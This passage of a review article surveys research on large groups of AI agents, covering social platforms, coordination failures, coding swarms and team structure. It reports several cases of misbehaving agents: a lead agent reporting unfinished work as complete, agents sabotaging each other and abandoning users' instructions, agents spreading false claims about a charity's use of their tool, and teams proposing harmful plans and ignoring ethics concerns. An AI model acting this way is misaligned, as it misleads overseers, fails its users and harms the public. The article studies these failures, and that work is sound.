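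The maths puzzle is the clearest example of a check that software enforced whether or not agents chose to comply. With the puzzle in place, two-thirds of new posts stayed pending. Zerhoudi and colleagues call it a failure because spam rose, but their figures appear to include posts still waiting for approval. If those posts stayed hidden, the puzzle may have kept spam from readers even as attempts to post it increased, much as the rule in CoordX World blocked crimes without stopping agents from attempting them.

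Some traits persisted through all six changes. Most agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, their tone stayed agreeable, and their vocabulary varied little between communities, though Zerhoudi and colleagues assessed vocabulary only by impression. They attribute this persistence to the underlying models, which a checklist cannot change. They describe a platform that needs a written step for every social act as "closer to an orchestration system than a social network". Central instructions can keep such a population active and orderly, but they also make it depend on one file, where a mistake would reach every agent that follows it.

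### Chirper.ai and a reminder to think of others

Chirper.ai, a network resembling X, hosted AI agents before Moltbook did. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 7 million English posts by 32,000 of its agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Each agent had a memory of its past actions, and most began with a backstory. The agents chose whom to follow, and 42.8 per cent of follows were mutual, about the same as among people.

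Here too, agents' posts grew less like their backstories over time. But connected agents also grew about six times more similar to each other in a year. The same happened among the 4,805 agents without backstories, so shared starting instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, which Li and colleagues did not find on Moltbook. The difference could be because Chirper's agents had memories, or because they had a full year to affect one another. A platform-wide change, such as a new model, could also have made connected agents more alike, and Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their study does not establish causes.

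About 31 per cent of Chirper's agents had posted something that an automated scorer rated as toxic. To reduce this, the researchers wrote a prompt that has an agent consider a post's harmful effects before deciding whether to share it. They tested it on 500 agents with a history of toxic posts. Half were asked only whether they would share one of their old toxic posts again, and the other half were first prompted to consider the post's harmful effects. The second group was 43 per cent less willing to share.

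The test recorded what agents said they would do, not what they later posted, and an agent may be more careful when answering a direct question than when browsing a feed. On Moltbook, such a reminder could reach every agent through the checklist, but it would work only on those that follow it. Ten accounts produced about a fifth of the content rated toxic, manipulative or malicious. If their owners want that content, or if simple scripts produce it, limiting how often an account can post is more likely to reduce it than a request to reflect.

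## Agents working together on shared projects

Moltbook's agents have no shared task, so their empty conversations don't delay any requested work. When a team of agents has to produce something, disorder leads to lost output. Agents may write code that never gets into the program, repeat one another's work, or leave out a fact that only one of them knew.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

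Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was new and real. For comparison, other agents searched alone, each in a section of code the researchers assigned.

Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the solitary agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The cooperating agents used about a third as many tokens per flaw, but roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories where the solitary agents had been told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search, which solitary agents could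 also be given.

The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the solitary agents found. Anthropic considers this overlap small enough to call the methods largely complementary, but it is more than half of the solitary agents' total. The group's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such teams to beat uncoordinated search in future.

This job is easy to share because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. The experiment also had 45 cooperating agents throughout, so it doesn't show whether 10 or 200 would have done better.

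### Ten to eighty agents building one game

Anthropic varied the number of agents on a harder job, giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in one code repository. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, and a change became part of the game only when an agent merged it.

Agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as the groups grew, and the share fell most steeply for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and the agents closed few of them. Many of the pull requests conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

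A larger group would have this problem even if its members worked just as carefully. Suppose any two agents have a 1 per cent chance of making conflicting changes. The chance that an agent's change conflicts with at least one other is

$$1 - 0.99^{N-1}$$

which is 9 per cent in a group of 10 and 55 per cent in a group of 80. The cause is crowding, since eight times as many agents are working on the same game. A project eight times as large might not suffer in the same way.

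The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of shared code. Assigning roles such as artistic direction and play testing, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. The games were bad in every version, so a high merge rate is evidence only that the agents could combine their work.

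### When agents make the same mistake

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches (separate lines of work in the repository) exactly the same name. In another group, whose members were free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a program that draws images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects had similar failures, although they could talk to one another. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity all tried to get their jobs accepted by sending requests constantly. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

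Similar agents add less information than their number suggests. If *n* agents each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.2, then 30 agents are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than five. Anthropic did not measure ρ. It expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. It also suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared procedures. However, the agents that built similar projects could already communicate, so a forum alone may not be enough.

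Groups of agents can also fail to use information their members have. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

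Making agents trust one another more could help here but would do harm elsewhere. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62 per cent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

A team may also fail because its members have been told to do different things. Anthropic had three copies of one model convert the same program, each into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

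How the conflict ended depended on the model. Each model had 120 four-hour runs, and 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, when one agent shut the others out, or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, though in some Mythos runs an agent won by force before the truce.

A truce between the agents is better than sabotage, but it can't give all three users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers abandoned their own instructions. The underlying problem was the assignments, which someone with authority over all three agents could have corrected at the start. Keeping teams small would not prevent this conflict, since it arose with only three agents.

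### The AI Village

Most of these experiments lasted hours, but the AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, has kept agents working towards common goals since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours. Kozobarich describes it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* and stresses that it is not a controlled experiment. The models, goals and working hours changed as the population grew, so the effect of adding agents can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

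The agents' memories need to be shortened regularly. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, the software prompts an agent every 40 actions to write down what it wants to remember, then starts a new session with those notes. Kozobarich observes that the notes tend to keep conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. The agents also write histories, onboarding guides and lists of lessons, but they rarely reread them and often learn the same lessons again. Being able to search the Village's history has not solved this problem.

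Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents could leave texts for their successors. The texts preserved knowledge only when later agents read and reworked them.

Records can also preserve mistakes. During a project on global poverty, the agents received a polite and probably automatic rejection from the charity Heifer International. They recorded it as a sign that their benefits checker was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

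The agents also have trouble telling when a job is finished. While discussing how to use a tool for asking people to carry out physical tasks, they took five minutes to expand a scavenger hunt into a plan for time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and an activation across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense, but together they obscured the original idea. At other times agents stopped too soon, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early.

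Such problems began before the Village grew large. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a project that began six weeks after the launch took 33 days and involved a nonexistent email list of 93 people. The agents still held the event, with about 25 guests instead of 100.

People still provide some of the order. Binksmith reports that the organisers usually send one message to set the goal and one to four more during the week. They also tend to split the chat into two rooms, which limits how many other agents each agent hears from.

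### A thousand agents in a fixed network

Designers can decide in advance which agents work together instead of letting them organise themselves. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) tested an early and much-cited attempt at this, MacNet, with GPT-3.5. MacNet arranges agents in a network whose connections all point forwards, so work never returns to an agent that has already handled it. An "actor" at each node produces work, and a "critic" on each connection suggests improvements before the next actor revises it.

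The largest networks had 64 nodes. If every node connects to every other, the number of agents is

$$64 + \frac{64 \times 63}{2} = 2080$$

so nearly all of the "over a thousand agents" were critics. Only the finished work moves on, without the discussion behind it. As a result, the amount that the last agent has to read grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square.

The quality of the work rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The researchers describe this with a logistic curve, where *n* is the number of nodes and the other letters are constants fitted to each type of network:

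$$f(n) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-\beta(\log n-\alpha)}} + \delta$$

The researchers recommend about 16 nodes, and most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents. The curve is weak evidence for a general law because it has four adjustable constants and only seven points to fit, from doubling 1 node up to 64. Some of the gain may also come from longer output, since going from 1 node to 16 made the output 7.5 times longer and the researchers note that longer work is more likely to meet detailed requirements.

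Teams did not improve results on every task. On short programming exercises, the best network of about four nodes solved 55 per cent, while a single agent reasoning step by step solved 61 per cent. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) reviews later work on scale and calls the results mixed.

### Central, decentralised and independent teams

A fair comparison of team structures has to give every team the same computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did so in tests of 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the members debate. Independent agents never communicate, and the software simply joins their answers together. A hybrid team has both a leader and discussion between members.

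| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, teams gained almost nothing over single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, because agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately. On a Minecraft crafting task, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams solved only 17 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a single agent. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team split researching the recipe and checking the inventory into separate jobs, although any agent could see both at once.

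Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 per cent that single agents failed. The amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other measures.

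Team size received much less attention. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns, *T*, that a team of *n* agents needs:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

For ten agents, the formula predicts 157 turns. With the study's budget of about 4,800 tokens per task, each turn would get about 31 tokens, compared with 667 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues call this a hard ceiling, but it depends on the fixed budget, and companies that use more agents usually pay for more computing. The formula also comes from averages for teams with different structures, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of structure.

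### Hundreds of coding agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, has described much larger teams. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents built a web browser in about a week, writing over a million lines of code. A Cursor engineer told Willison that about 2,000 were running at the peak. The company had first tried several team structures that failed.

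At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To stop two of them from taking the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Even a lock that works perfectly sets a limit. If each agent needs the lock for a share *s* of its working time, then

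$$\text{output} \le \min\left(N, \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

where output is measured in agents working at full speed. If *s* is one third, the team never gets more done than three agents would, however many join.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent read it. That removed the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe tasks and none took responsibility for the difficult parts. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy.

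Putting one agent in charge created a different problem. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a lead agent that had to plan, assign tasks, review code and merge it. It began to pause at random, hand out too few tasks and report unfinished work as complete. An "integrator" that checked every change also failed, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it, much as they had for the lock.

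The structure that worked divides both the planning and the coding. A planner splits the goal into parts and can assign subplanners to them. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, then reports to the planner that requested the task. Workers never communicate with one another, so adding workers does not increase how much each one has to read.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once and got in one another's way. When Cursor allowed small errors, other agents soon corrected them and the error rate stayed low and steady, which fits the earlier calculation of errors and corrections.

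### A second version of the same team

The browser still fell far short of polished software, as Lin concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor rebuilt the system and set the old and new versions the same task, to recreate the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5 as the model for all agents, the difference was enormous:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
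|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

In the old system, 1,173 agents had edited the most contested file. The team saved 68,000 changes, but much of that activity was agents undoing or duplicating one another's work. Three of the team's packages did the same kind of job.

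The new system addresses each of these problems. Planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and the code links to them. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent combines them. Unlike the old integrator, it steps in only then, so most work doesn't have to wait. Agents can flag files that have grown too large, and another agent then splits them up. Several reviewers check the work with different information, and some run on different models, which makes them less likely to miss the same error.

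Agents also maintain a "field guide" of lessons for their successors. The software automatically adds the guide's index to every agent's prompt and limits its length. In the Village, by contrast, agents had to remember that a guide existed and decide to open it.

Every version of the new system eventually passed all the tests. However, Cursor introduced the remedies together and did not vary the number of agents, so the comparison cannot show which remedies mattered or how the number of agents affected the results. The job was unusually well defined, with a clear manual and a database with objectively right answers, and Cursor has a product to sell. The system also did not suit every model. GPT-5.6 Sol fell into what Lin calls "runaway spirals", and Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead.

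A stronger model could partly make up for bad organisation. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, the old system also passed every test, but it needed 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

Cursor's experience seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that roles and a chief executive made little difference. One likely reason is that Anthropic changed only the instructions, while Cursor also changed the software that controls what agents see and how their work is combined. The tasks also differed, since a manual answers many questions that the designers of a new game have to argue about.

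### What agents lose when they divide the work

Splitting a job among agents keeps each agent's task small, but it can also separate the task from the rules that should apply to it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 jobs where the most profitable answer was harmful. In one job, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and in another, a news service could get more views by recommending misinformation.

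Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. People who rated the business proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them gave single agents 0.72 for ethics and teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues.

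Reviewers often failed to help. In one run, an agent proposed a method that would maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague did so despite having written a more balanced method itself. Reviewers commonly only ran the existing tests, and adding more review alone did not fix the problem.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents with different structures, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on either structure or size. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. A plausible explanation is that three agents are already enough to divide the work and lose sight of the whole, so having 16 makes the problem only slightly worse. The study did not cover teams of hundreds.

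The choice of model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consultancy jobs shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, but on the news job it stayed at 0.14. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone. Shen and colleagues suggest adding agents that monitor the whole team, or constraints that apply to all of its work, but have tested neither.
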